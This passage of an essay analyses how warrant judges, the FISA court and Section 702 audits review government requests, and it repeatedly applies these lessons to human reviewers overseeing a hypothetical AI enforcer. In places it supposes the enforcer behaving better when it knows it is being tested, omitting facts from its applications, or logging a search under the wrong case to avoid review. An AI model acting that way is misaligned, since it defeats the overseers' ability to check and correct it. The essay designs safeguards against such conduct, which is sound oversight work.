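| 50 | Catches 10% | 5 | 99.5% | 45 |
| 5 | Catches 80% | 4 | 99.6% | 1 |

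The approval rates of the careless reviewer and the careful one whose applicant sends only five bad requests differ by a tenth of a percentage point, but the first approved 45 unfounded requests and the second approved one. In general, if a share *u* of requests is unfounded and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, the approval rate is 1 − *uc* and the share of all requests wrongly approved is *u*(1 − *c*). The approval rate determines only the product *uc*, and many pairs of *u* and *c* have the same product.

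Utah's judges denied about 6.4% of first submissions, excluding withdrawals. If they caught every unfounded application, about 6.4% were unfounded and none of those were approved. If they caught one in three, about 19% were unfounded, and nearly 13% of all first submissions were approved without good grounds. The researchers say they don't know what share of the applications deserved approval.

A lower approval rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. A reviewer who refused every twenty-fifth request without opening it would approve 96%, the same as the careful reviewer in the first row, but on average would catch only two of the 50 unfounded requests and turn away 38 sound ones. The researchers doubt that any judge works like this, and the long review times for denials support that view.

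The third row of the table describes an applicant that screens its own requests. Police have good reason to do this, because a failed application wastes an officer's time and a court may later throw out evidence from a bad warrant. In some Utah districts, prosecutors commonly read applications before a judge sees them. Bar-Gill and Friedman's officer, who drops weak applications because he can't predict the magistrate, also screens his own requests. If a strict reviewer causes this screening, most of the benefit comes from weak requests never being made, and the approval rate rises because the review works.

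The applicant's restraint may depend on the reviewer's care. Suppose the careful reviewer in the third row becomes careless, and the applicant notices and stops screening. Unfounded requests rise from 5 to 50, the reviewer now catches 10% of them, and the number wrongly approved rises from 1 to 45. The approval rate falls only from 99.6% to 99.5%.

Applicants can also learn to write better requests without having better evidence. De Figueiredo and colleagues expect officers to learn how judges interpret the standard and adjust their requests to meet it. The stock narratives in the San Diego warrants may be an example. Refusals then fall, which can look like screening from outside, but the unfounded requests are still there and are harder to catch. An AI enforcer that had read all its reviewers' past decisions would presumably learn this faster than any police department.

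The same arithmetic applies to the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and to people who approve the requests of today's AI systems. The court rules on applications for secret surveillance, and critics have often accused it of rubber-stamping them because it refuses so few.

### Evidence that would tell the cases apart

Review time is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is mainly useful for showing that a judge didn't read everything. Forty-six seconds is too short to read 2,700 words, but a judge who takes twenty minutes may not have read them either. Requiring a minimum time wouldn't help much. De Figueiredo and colleagues point out that a compulsory timer would make officers wait longer and might not change how long judges spend reading. Telling judges about their own habits might do more, since those the researchers spoke to were shocked that any review took less than a minute.

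The inventories that officers return after a search show how often searches find what the officer was looking for, so they can test the judge as well as the officer. As far as de Figueiredo and colleagues could learn from talking to judges, courts have no routine for reporting these results to the judge who approved the search. They intend to study the results in Utah, but their 2025 article doesn't report them. Interpreting the results requires knowing how likely success should have been. A 1982 survey asked 166 judges to express probable cause as a percentage. The average answer was about 45% and the most common was 50%, but answers ranged from 10% to 90%. A 2016 survey of 124 judges found an average just under 50%. If judges really refuse any search less likely to succeed than that, well over half of the searches they approve should succeed.

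A high average success rate can still hide a group of searches that were unlikely to succeed. If 900 searches each had a 90% chance of success and 100 had a 5% chance, the overall success rate would be about 82%, which would not reveal the 100 that no judge should have approved. Comparing the searches approved in under a minute with the rest, or one judge's approvals with another's, would be more useful. Comparing judges is fair only if applications are assigned to them at random, and in Utah officers can choose when to apply, which may affect which judge they get.

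The right success rate also depends on the standard. At the illustrative 20% threshold for searching the closed settlement, every search could be justified even if nearly four in five found no captives.

A reviewer can also reread the approved requests. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with very weak grounds. In one, the police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA swabs from two suspects without giving any facts to connect the DNA to the gun. The researchers then read 40 of the warrants that had been approved in a minute or less. One of these, which a judge had approved in 39 seconds, authorized the police to seize a rose gold iPhone with a broken screen protector but didn't say whose it was. The researchers think that mistake was probably harmless, but as written the warrant covered anyone's rose gold iPhone.

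The descriptions of these cases don't include the share of the sample that was unfounded, so nobody can use them to fill in the table. A sample of that size would be enough if second readers applied a clear standard and counted the unfounded approvals. Among 231 approvals from the careless reviewer in the second row, about ten should be unfounded. The careful reviewer in the first row would produce two or three, and the one in the third row probably none. To avoid bias, the second readers should see refused requests mixed in with approved ones and not know which are which. Utah couldn't run that test because the refused applications are gone. To check its reviewers this way, a framework would have to keep every refused and withdrawn request.

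Rereading is limited, though, because a second reader sees the same documents as the first. According to press reports, the judge who approved the Breonna Taylor raid signed five warrants in twelve minutes, but a slower reader might also have missed the lies in the application.

All the research described so far looks at real applications, and nobody knows for certain which of those are unfounded. Testers can avoid this problem by writing applications with deliberate flaws. Out of twenty such applications, the reviewer who catches 80% of bad requests should refuse about sixteen and the one who catches 10% should refuse about two, which is a clearer difference than any set of approval rates would show.

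For the settlement, a test application might claim that a truck turned back at the gate on a night when the attached satellite image shows an empty road. Another might present evidence about the gatehouse and ask to search the school. The enforcer shouldn't write these applications or know when they are coming, since it could then behave better while the reviewers were being tested. An outside tester would have to slip them into the queue and, if the reviewers approved any, cancel those before anybody acted on them. Since applicants swear to their evidence, the framework would also need a rule that lets the tester file false statements.

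Reviewers who know about the tests might protect their scores by refusing everything doubtful, and in a real case that could leave the woman who wrote the message stuck in her community. The tester should also plant some sound applications and count how many the reviewers wrongly refuse.

With those results, a reader can use the approval rate to estimate how many unfounded requests were approved. If a reviewer catches 80% of the planted flaws, refuses almost none of the sound applications, and turns down 40 out of 1,000 real requests, then about 50 of the 1,000 were unfounded and about 10 of those were approved. That estimate holds only if the planted flaws are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

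## The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and individual applications

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a federal court that decides in secret whether the US government may wiretap or search people it suspects of working for a foreign power. It is probably the closest human equivalent of a body that would authorize an AI enforcer's interventions. Almost every case comes from the executive branch. The judges normally hear only its side, and the targets usually don't know there is a case. The number of applications the court refuses is a poor guide to the changes its judges require or the problems they miss.

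### Where the court came from

For decades, presidents approved national security wiretaps without asking a judge. In *Keith* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups it regards as a security threat, but left open whether it needs one when the target is a foreign power or its agent. A few years later, a Senate committee led by Frank Church documented how intelligence agencies had spied on Americans, including Martin Luther King Jr., for political reasons. Congress then passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which set up the court.

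According to the reference site PolicyRisk, the Chief Justice picks the court's eleven judges from the federal district courts for a single seven-year term, and the Senate doesn't vote on the choice. The agencies that apply to the court therefore can't choose the judges or reward them with another term. But until 2009 the court worked inside the headquarters of the Justice Department, which files the applications. Judge Reggie Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, mentioned its move out of the building in a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

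### From the FBI's file to the judge

An application starts with an FBI agent who is investigating somebody. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes the next steps. The agent fills in a form that sets out the evidence and explains why the FBI needs secret surveillance. Supervisors and lawyers at several levels of the FBI approve the form. A lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division then turns it into an application to the court, adding any other information the agent supplies. The lawyer therefore relies on the agent to learn what is in the file.

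The application must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses or is about to use the phone line or account that the FBI wants to monitor. It doesn't have to show that the surveillance is likely to produce evidence of a crime, as an application for an ordinary search warrant does. The FBI's director or deputy director must certify that normal investigative methods couldn't reasonably get the information, and the Attorney General or a senior deputy must approve the final version.

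The FBI has its own check on accuracy, the Woods Procedures. The agent builds a file with a document supporting each factual statement in the application, and a supervisor confirms that the documents are there. The FBI introduced this check in 2001 because the court had raised concerns in November 2000 about errors in 75 applications from terrorism investigations.

The government normally sends the court a nearly final version of its application, called a proposed application, at least seven days before it wants a ruling. According to Walton, a staff lawyer reads it, often phones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that lists any weaknesses. That week's duty judge, one of the court's eleven, reads both documents and reaches a provisional view, which might be to approve the request, attach conditions, ask for more facts or hold a hearing. The staff lawyer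 passes this on to the department, which can then add facts, ask for less, argue its case at a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop the request.

At a hearing, the judge questions the department's lawyer and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance. Nobody represents the target. If the judge approves, surveillance of an American can last up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

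This review is more thorough than a Utah judge's review of a warrant, which typically takes three minutes. But the targets of this court's orders generally haven't been able to challenge them later in open court, as defendants sometimes can with ordinary warrants. So the judge's reading of the application has usually been the only time anyone outside the executive branch examined the evidence.

### Two counts of the same year

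The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court refused 21 applications in the roughly forty years before Donald Trump took office in January 2017. Walton objected to the conclusions people drew from an approval rate of over 99%. The Attorney General's yearly figures covered only final applications, and by then the government had already changed or dropped many proposals, often because a judge had indicated that he wouldn't approve them. Walton added that judges in ordinary criminal cases refused wiretap applications even less often, turning down five of 13,593 from 2008 to 2012.

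Walton (2013) gave Congress a first measurement of these changes in October 2013. From July to September of that year, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted to it, either to the information the government provided or to the powers the government received. He warned that the changes came out of informal conversations, and that deciding whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it could be a judgment call.

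The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted in the technology magazine CIO, called the data practically useless without a better idea of what kind of changes the court was demanding. He doubted that the judges were pushing back very hard. Adding a fact about a phone number and removing half the targets could each count as one substantive change.

Texas Public Radio (2013) read Walton's letter as the court's denial that it was a rubber stamp. The station added that the court could also be accused of working too closely with government lawyers, because its staff might meet them as often as two or three times a week. Walton's range went as low as once or twice a month, and reviewers have to talk to applicants to ask them questions. Still, nobody at those meetings represented the target's interests.

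The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the courts to publish their own yearly count, which appears in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The report for 2017 lists 26 of 1,614 applications as denied in full and 50 as denied in part. Some of the increase from 21 refusals in forty years comes from the counting method, because the courts' office counts a proposal as denied if the government drops it after learning that the judge would refuse. The share of applications approved, which must exclude those the court modified, also fell from 79% in 2016 to 71% in 2017. The new method can't explain that fall, since the courts' office published both figures.

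The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress its own 2025 figures together with those of the courts' office. Both sets of figures cover applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both.

| Applications in 2025 | Courts' office | Justice Department |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Proposed applications | Final applications |
| Total | 257 | 254 |
| Granted as proposed | 157 | Not given |
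| Modified | 82 | 8 |
| Denied in part | 15 | None reported |
| Denied in full | 3 | None reported |

The courts reported that the judges granted 61% of applications as proposed and changed or refused the other 39%. The department reported that the judges modified about 3% of the 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance and refused none.

The two counts differ because the courts' office compares the judge's decision with the government's proposed application, while the Justice Department compares it with the final one. Suppose the government proposes to monitor a suspect for 90 days, and the judge says he will allow only 60. The government then files a final application for 60 days, which the judge signs. The courts' office records a modified order, while the Justice Department records an approval without changes. If the judge had also refused to let the FBI monitor one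 of the suspect's accounts, the courts' office would have recorded a partial denial, and the department would still have recorded an approval.

The two totals differ by three, which is also the number of full denials. The government probably dropped those three proposals before filing a final version. The gap is easiest to see in a much smaller category, requests for business records. The government made three in 2025, and the courts' office counted all three as modified, while the department counted none.

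The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts explains in its report for 2024 that an order counts as modified if, for example, the judge shortens it, changes the description of the target or imposes a new reporting duty. An order doesn't count as modified if the judge's questions only lead the government to add facts that support probable cause. The published figures therefore leave out how often judges made the government strengthen its evidence. Walton's 24.4% also included those cases, so it can't be compared directly with the later figures.

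The judges also changed applications more often in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 they granted 228 of 308 comparable applications as proposed, or 74%, compared with 61% in 2025. As with the Utah warrants, the rate alone can't show whether the judges became stricter or the applications became worse.

Walton's defence is a good answer to the charge that the judges approve whatever they receive. A framework could provide the same kind of evidence about an AI enforcer by counting every request from its first draft and publishing what the reviewers changed and which facts they asked for. But the judges can only question what the government gives them, and a 2016 case showed how much it could leave out.

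### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the government applied to wiretap Carter Page, a former foreign policy adviser to Trump's presidential campaign. The court approved the surveillance on 21 October and renewed it in January, April and June 2017, so it lasted about eleven months. A different judge ruled each time. The first application received more scrutiny than usual inside the Justice Department, where several senior officials read it before it went to the court.

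The Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) identified at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. The FBI had first wanted to wiretap Page in August 2016, but government lawyers decided it needed more evidence. On 19 September the investigators received reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer. Fusion GPS, a Washington research firm, had hired him to look into Trump's connections with Russia. He relied on one main contact, who collected information from other people. The Inspector General found that Steele's reports played a "central and essential role" in the decision to apply.

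Seven of the errors were already in the first application. Another government agency had told the FBI that Page was its approved "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. Page had told that agency about his contacts with a Russian intelligence officer, and one of its employees thought he had been candid. The FBI cited his contacts with the same officer as evidence against him without mentioning that he had reported them.

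The FBI also wrote that Steele's earlier reports had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". According to the agent who handled Steele, the FBI had corroborated only some of them, and none had been used in a criminal proceeding. The application also left out a recorded conversation in which Page said he had "literally never met" Paul Manafort, then the campaign's manager. One of Steele's reports claimed that Page acted as Manafort's go-between with Russia.

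The renewals repeated all seven errors and added ten more. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main contact, whose account contradicted important parts of Steele's reports. In the second and third renewal applications, the FBI wrote only that it had found this person "truthful and cooperative", which would have led a judge to think that the interview supported Steele.

Before the last renewal, the supervisory agent who had to swear to the application asked for a definite answer on whether Page had been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into the agency's email and sent it to the agent, who relied on it and signed.

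Thirteen of the 17 items are mainly about facts that the FBI left out. Even a judge who reads every word of an application can't notice a missing fact unless something else in the application hints at it. Asking the applicant may not help either. In September 2016 the Justice Department's lawyer asked the FBI agent on the case whether Page had any relationship with the other agency. The agent replied that the relationship was "dated" and outside the relevant period, although the FBI already had information that contradicted him.

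Having four judges did not help either. If each had an independent 80% chance of noticing a serious problem, all four would miss it only about 1 time in 600 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But their chances weren't independent, because each judge relied on the same FBI team's account of the evidence, and the FBI carried the first seven errors into every renewal. An AI enforcer's reviewers would have the same problem if they took turns reading the enforcer's own summary of the settlement.

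The test with planted flaws would also have to include some omissions. A reviewer could catch every application in which the satellite image contradicts the text and still miss one in which the enforcer left out an interview with a former member who says that people come and go as they like. The omitted facts would have to be ones that a reviewer could find by asking for the underlying records.

The Page case doesn't prove that the court would have refused the applications if it had known everything, and the Inspector General declined to speculate about that. His office concluded that errors in the applications made the evidence look stronger than it was. It found no documents or testimony showing that political bias influenced the decision to seek the wiretap, or that the agents who helped to prepare the applications deliberately misled anyone, but it also received no satisfactory explanation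 for the errors.

His later review found what the judges had missed because it drew on far more evidence. His staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 people. Few other targets could expect such a thorough review, and Page probably got one mainly because of his link to a presidential campaign. The report came out in December 2019, more than two years after the surveillance ended, so it couldn't prevent any of the eleven months Page was under surveillance.

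Later reviewers make mistakes too. The Inspector General corrected his report twice in the two weeks after publishing it. One correction concerned what Steele's main contact had told the FBI about a phone call. The report had said there was "no discussion" of WikiLeaks, the site that published hacked Democratic Party emails, but the contact had said only that he or she did not recall any. *The Inspector General Report on Carter Page Fails to Meet the Standard* (2019), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, agreed that the applications contained significant errors but argued that the report had errors of exactly the same kind. Outsiders could look for mistakes in the report because it was public, but the applications were secret when the judges approved them.

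### Twenty-nine other applications

To find out whether the Page case was an exception, the Inspector General examined 29 other applications to surveil Americans, all of which the court had approved between October 2014 and September 2019. The auditors visited eight FBI offices and compared each application with its Woods file, the documents that should support every statement in the application.

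The FBI couldn't find the original file for four applications. In each of the other 25, the auditors found apparent errors or inadequately supported statements, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in one. They reported this in March 2020, and within days the court ordered the government to determine whether any of the errors had invalidated its approvals. The court thus learned from a later review how unreliable the applications it had approved were.

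The Justice Department eventually reported 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. It called only four of the errors material, meaning that they could have influenced the judge's decision on probable cause, and concluded that none had undermined the court's decisions. The Woods files lacked proper support for another 209 statements, but the FBI later found the support elsewhere. The FBI also searched for the Woods files of more than 7,000 applications and found that at least 183 files were missing or incomplete.

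Most of the errors look trivial, including 38 typing mistakes and 42 wrong dates. If these are typical, critics are wrong to treat all 209 errors as evidence of unjustified wiretaps. But even by the department's own judgment, four errors were material, and they appeared in three applications, about one in ten. In one of these applications, the FBI wrote that the target had expressed support for an organization but left out evidence that the target had said so to provoke the police.

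The department also judged which of its own errors were material, because the Inspector General took no position on that question. In one application, the department classed as immaterial an error about the target's travel. The application said the target had returned from a country that worried counterintelligence officials, but the file showed a return from a country on another continent. The rest of the evidence may have been strong enough that the error did not matter, but nobody outside the government has been able to check.

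The auditors chose the 29 applications themselves instead of drawing them at random from the 3,399 in that period, so the error rate they found is not a reliable estimate for the rest. They also looked only for unsupported statements, not for relevant facts that the FBI had left out, which were the main problem in the Page case. The department's follow-up reported some omissions, but its lawyers didn't begin reviewing samples of applications specifically for completeness until May 2020.

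These findings came almost twenty years after the FBI adopted the Woods Procedures to fix the same kind of problem. The Justice Department had been checking samples of applications all along, but it told the FBI in advance which ones it would check. It has since said it will stop giving this notice.

In July 2021 the FBI also changed who swears to an application. A manager at headquarters used to do it, usually without detailed knowledge of the case, and now the agent running the investigation normally does. This may be the reform that matters most for an enforcer, because someone who knows the evidence is more likely to notice what the application leaves out and is easier to hold responsible for the omission. The reform has limits, though, because some of the people who knew the evidence best in the Page case failed to pass it on.

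### Lawyers from outside

In 2013 the law gave the court no way to invite the views of anyone outside the government. Walton could name only one instance in which a private party had argued before the court against a government directive. That party was Yahoo, which refused to comply with directives in 2007. The court heard both sides before it ruled in April 2008.

Since 2015, the USA FREEDOM Act has required the court to appoint an outside lawyer as amicus curiae ("friend of the court") when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless the court finds that this would not be appropriate. The court may also appoint one in any other case. In April 2024 Congress extended the duty to the yearly approval of surveillance programmes under Section 702 of FISA, with a further exception where an appointment would cause undue delay. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts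 counted seven appointments, shared among five people, in 2024, when the court received 352 applications outside Section 702.

An outside lawyer can tell the judges that the government has misread the law, which they are less likely to hear from the government. But the duty to appoint one depends on the legal question the application raises. An application that relies on familiar law but omits facts, like those for Page, wouldn't normally trigger it. The judge could still choose to appoint one, but would probably do so only after suspecting that something was wrong.

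Even then, an amicus who received only the application would know no more than the judge. To discover that Page had reported his Russian contacts, the amicus would have needed to see the FBI's file or ask the other agency directly. If a framework gave the settlement's members an advocate, the advocate would likewise need to look through the enforcer's records for evidence in the settlement's favour, and to question former members without the enforcer choosing which ones. The advocate would also have to keep the search secret from the elders until it happened, and so couldn't ask the people who would know best whether the gate is locked.

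## When a court approves a programme instead of a case

In 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received 257 applications to wiretap or search particular targets, few enough for a judge to read each one. That year, US intelligence agencies also collected the communications of about 350,000 other targets under Section 702 of FISA, and no judge approved any of them individually. Section 702 works by programme approval, in which the court authorizes a whole category of surveillance and the rules that govern it, and the agencies then decide the individual cases.

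The court would find it hard to review every target individually. If its eleven judges gave each target three minutes, the typical time for a Utah warrant, each judge would need about 1,590 hours a year, or 40 full-time weeks. The court also approves programmes because Congress decided in 2008 that the government could target foreigners abroad, the only people Section 702 covers, without individual court orders.

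### What the judge can check

Much of what the public knows about the programme's recent workings comes from the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), published by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. The board normally has five members but had only one at the time, and Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the doubts this caused.

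Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court certifications, each for one category of intelligence. The current four cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking. They also submit rules on whom the agencies may target, how analysts may search the data afterwards, and what the agencies may keep or share. The judge must find that the rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, both as written and as the agencies have applied them. An outside lawyer also advises the court.

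Once the court approves the programme, analysts choose the targets. An analyst who wants to collect from an email address must reasonably judge that everyone known to use it is a foreigner abroad, and that the target is likely to have or receive information in one of the four categories. The government can then compel a communications company to help.

A judge can do a good deal by reviewing rules alone. Congress added the drug category in 2024, and the agencies sent the court their proposed rules that December. Under FISA, information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it relates to a listed threat, but information about an American counts only if it is necessary to protect the country against that threat. In February 2025 the court found that the rules of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA didn't properly reflect this difference. The judge expected the new category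 to bring in plenty of material about Americans' drug crimes that might help a prosecutor but wasn't necessary in this sense. The court refused those rules and approved the agencies' rewritten version in April. It also ordered the agencies to send it random samples of their searches for information about Americans, with the written reasons and the results.

A judge reading one application at a time might never have noticed that fault, because each application could look reasonable even if the rule was bad. The correction also applied to every later case.

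The judge can't tell from the rules whether a particular email address belongs to a trafficker or to his cousin. The errors in the Carter Page applications were similar. The rules were sound, but the FBI left out facts. The court depends on compliance reports to learn of such errors. The NSA's rate of compliance with the targeting rules was at least 99.82% from mid-2021 to late 2024. The remainder, at most 0.18%, is the number of known incidents in six months divided by the average number of addresses and phone numbers under surveillance. If each of 2025's targets had only one address or number, 0.18% would be about 630 incidents every six months. Incidents include late paperwork as well as wrong targets, so the rate doesn't show how many people the NSA monitored without good reason.

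### How the violations came to light

When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI receives data from the roughly 3% of targets who are relevant to its own national security investigations. Its agents may search that data for an American's name, phone number or email address. The rules the court approved require a specific factual basis to believe the search will retrieve foreign intelligence, except in some searches for evidence of a crime.

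FBI staff broke that rule many times. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that favours a warrant requirement, cites an April 2022 court opinion that counted more than 278,000 improper searches. The government released the opinion a year later. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, reports in its briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026) that agents ran searches on protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign without good grounds.

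The judges had approved the rules in advance, so they had to learn about such violations from later audits. Justice Department lawyers usually reviewed searches at twenty to thirty FBI field offices and reported the violations they found. The people whose names the agents had searched were unlikely to complain, because nobody tells them and they have very few ways to find out, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues in an article on Techdirt's *section 702* page.

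One cause was the software, which until summer 2021 included Section 702 data in a search of the FBI's systems unless the agent opted out. After the FBI reversed the default, searches for Americans fell from about 3.2 million in the first half of the year to 223,041 in the second. The new default explains only part of the drop, because nearly all of the first-half searches came from a few very large batches in which one user looked for possible victims of Russian hackers.

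In April 2024 Congress wrote stricter rules into law. Before searching for an American, an FBI employee must now write down the reason and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. Reported searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The audits found that 98.66% of searches in the law's first year complied with the rules.

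The figure of 5,518 is too low, though nobody knows by how much. In August 2024 Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a filter tool that let staff search for Americans without any of these steps. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which defends the programme, describes a dropdown menu for narrowing a search to particular participants. An agent could call up a foreign target's messages, pick one American from the menu and read only her exchanges with him. The FBI had treated this filtering as part of the first search, so it didn't log, justify or count it. The auditors checked every search in the log, so their audit didn't cover these.

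PCLOB's staff think the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the first search would usually have returned the same messages. That is a fair point about what the agent could see, but the purpose of a search is to find one person's messages among thousands, and the law requires a written reason when that person is an American. The Brennan Center is more convincing when it argues that neither the 2024 count nor the compliance rate can be accepted as reported.

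### The ruling of March 2026

The Justice Department told the court about the filter in February 2025, and the FBI switched it off the following month. The FBI later brought back a modified version with the department's approval, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian report that draws on the magazine *WIRED*.

On 17 March 2026 the court ruled on the filters again. The ruling is secret, so this account relies on press reports. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites a *New York Times* report that the court treated narrowing the results to one American's messages as a search for that person. The court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filtering tools but allowed another year of collection. The Brennan Center says the NSA and the CIA were reportedly using similar tools.

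Two days later the government issued a fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), that put the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9%. According to the small print, the rate covers "FBI-identified" searches, so anything the FBI didn't regard as a search for an American couldn't lower it.

By law the government had until 13 September to declassify the ruling or publish a summary. On 26 October Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote to the responsible officials to demand its release. EPIC, a privacy group, has since sued to obtain it, and the Justice Department is reportedly appealing against the ruling. The ruling was still unpublished on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net.

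A court may find serious problems with a programme and still renew it because the judge has few good ways to refuse. If a judge turns down one wiretap, the government loses only that wiretap, but turning down Section 702 would cut off a source that contributed to 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025. The court could refuse the drug rules more easily because that collection hadn't started.

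### Whether each search should need a warrant

More than 25 civil society groups want Congress to require a warrant or other court order before anyone searches the data for an American's private communications. They point out that the government would need a court order to target the American directly, but agents can get some of the same messages without one by searching the database. The groups' November letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, adds that AI tools are making it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data at scale. The Brennan Center mainly argues that the FBI and the Justice Department have had many chances to police these searches themselves and have failed.

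Locke Step argues that the Inspector General could find the FBI's 17 significant errors and omissions in the Carter Page case only because there were sworn applications to check. Opponents cite the same case as proof that a warrant is useless, since the FBI got court orders despite those errors. The written reasons that the FBI must now record also give reviewers something to check, but nobody swears to them.

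The government argues that it already holds these messages lawfully and that a search collects nothing new. All three federal appeals courts that have considered the question allow the agencies to collect Americans' messages incidentally without a warrant. However, Locke Step notes that one of them, the Second Circuit, held in 2019 that a later search is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. A federal judge in Brooklyn then ruled that the FBI's searches for one US resident's messages were unconstitutional, although she did not exclude the evidence.

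The practical objection is stronger. Agents often search at the start of an inquiry, to find out whether a tip is worth pursuing, and at that point they would seldom have probable cause. PCLOB's staff describe an American who had picked out infrastructure sites for a possible attack in 2023. Repeated searches as he moved between messaging platforms helped the FBI disrupt the plot within a month of first identifying him. Agents also search for people whom foreign hackers have targeted, and the FBI can't show that a victim is a foreign agent. It could ask a victim for consent, but not the millions of possible victims in the 2021 batches.

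More paperwork might also deter agents from making searches they should make. Justice Department officials suggested that form-filling, constant audits and fear of discipline were already doing this. The evidence is anecdotal, since neither the department nor the FBI has studied the decline in searches systematically. The department has also heard that some staff avoid running a search by reading through the data by hand, which would expose more people's messages than a search would.

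The number of searches is a weaker objection to individual warrants than it used to be. Requiring a warrant for each of the 119,383 searches in 2022 would have overwhelmed the court. The 7,413 searches reported for 2025 would still be nearly five times the 1,614 applications the court handled in 2017. A narrower rule could cover only the searches that the FBI classes as sensitive, such as those for politicians, journalists and religious figures. There were 839 of these in 2025, up from 227 in 2024, and adding them to the court's current work would make about 1,100 applications a year.

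Neither rule would have caught the filter, because an agent who doesn't think he is making a search won't apply for a warrant.

### An approval that outlasted the law

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, the day after the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Most of the opposition came from Democrats who objected to the acting Director of National Intelligence, and Locke Step counts 19 Republicans who voted no because the bill had no warrant requirement. Collection continued because the law lets it run until the court's certifications expire, which the Brennan Center calculates will happen on 17 March 2027.

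In November Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced collection, but argued for a quick renewal so that internet companies wouldn't refuse to comply. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Senator Mark Warner thinks the law can be renewed this year only as part of a larger bill. Reform groups object that putting it in the annual defence bill would prevent a separate vote on a warrant requirement. In April the House passed a renewal that would run until 2029 and have FBI lawyers, instead of supervisors, approve FBI searches. The Senate voted 47 to 52 in June against taking it up. By early December Congress had not restored the law.

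A framework that approved its enforcer's work a year at a time would have to decide in advance what happens if the communities vote to withdraw one of the enforcer's powers partway through the year. The standing approval might let the enforcer go on using that power for months. Stopping immediately could leave rescues half finished, so a short winding-down period with no new cases might be better.

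### Approving rules for the enforcer

An enforcer that watched thousands of communities would also push its reviewers from judging cases to judging rules. Suppose it asked for permission to examine electricity use and purchase records in any community where departures fall sharply. The settlement, where departures went from about thirty a year to none, would qualify. Reviewers could reasonably ask whether a fall in departures is good evidence of captivity, how long the enforcer may keep the records, and whether it may use them to look for other offences. But they wouldn't find out if the enforcer had miscounted the settlement's departures or ignored people who left by another road.

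Later audits would have to find those mistakes, and a small sample is enough to find common ones. If reviewers picked 300 of 350,000 decisions at random and found all of them sound, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were unfounded, because if the rate were 1% or more, all 300 would be sound at most about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But almost 3,500 decisions could still be unfounded. The sample would also probably miss rare abuses. If the enforcer had made a hundred searches to help one faction in the settlement, the sample would have only about an 8% chance of including any of them. Reviewers would therefore need to check every search in the most sensitive categories, such as searches for a community's leaders or for members who have complained about the enforcer.

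Even a complete audit covers only what the enforcer has logged. The enforcer might hold messages from the settlement because it was monitoring an arms dealer who wrote to somebody there. If it then sorted those messages by sender to find the woman who asked for help, it might log this as part of the arms case. The framework's rules would have to count the sorting as a search of the settlement, and the reviewers would need a log of what the enforcer had read, kept on machines it doesn't control.

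## How review after the act works and where it fails

Overseers learned of the FBI's improper searches only after agents had made them, mostly by reading the agents' logs. Reviewers can also hear from the person affected, cancel the decision and order compensation. But any stage of the process can fail, and several did in Michigan, where a computer system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud.

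### One accusation from start to finish

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits in Michigan from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him that he hadn't been eligible, that he had deliberately misled it, and that he owed $19,910. In his lawsuit, he blamed the agency's automated system, MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). He got the findings reversed, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). His case went through the usual steps of a later review.

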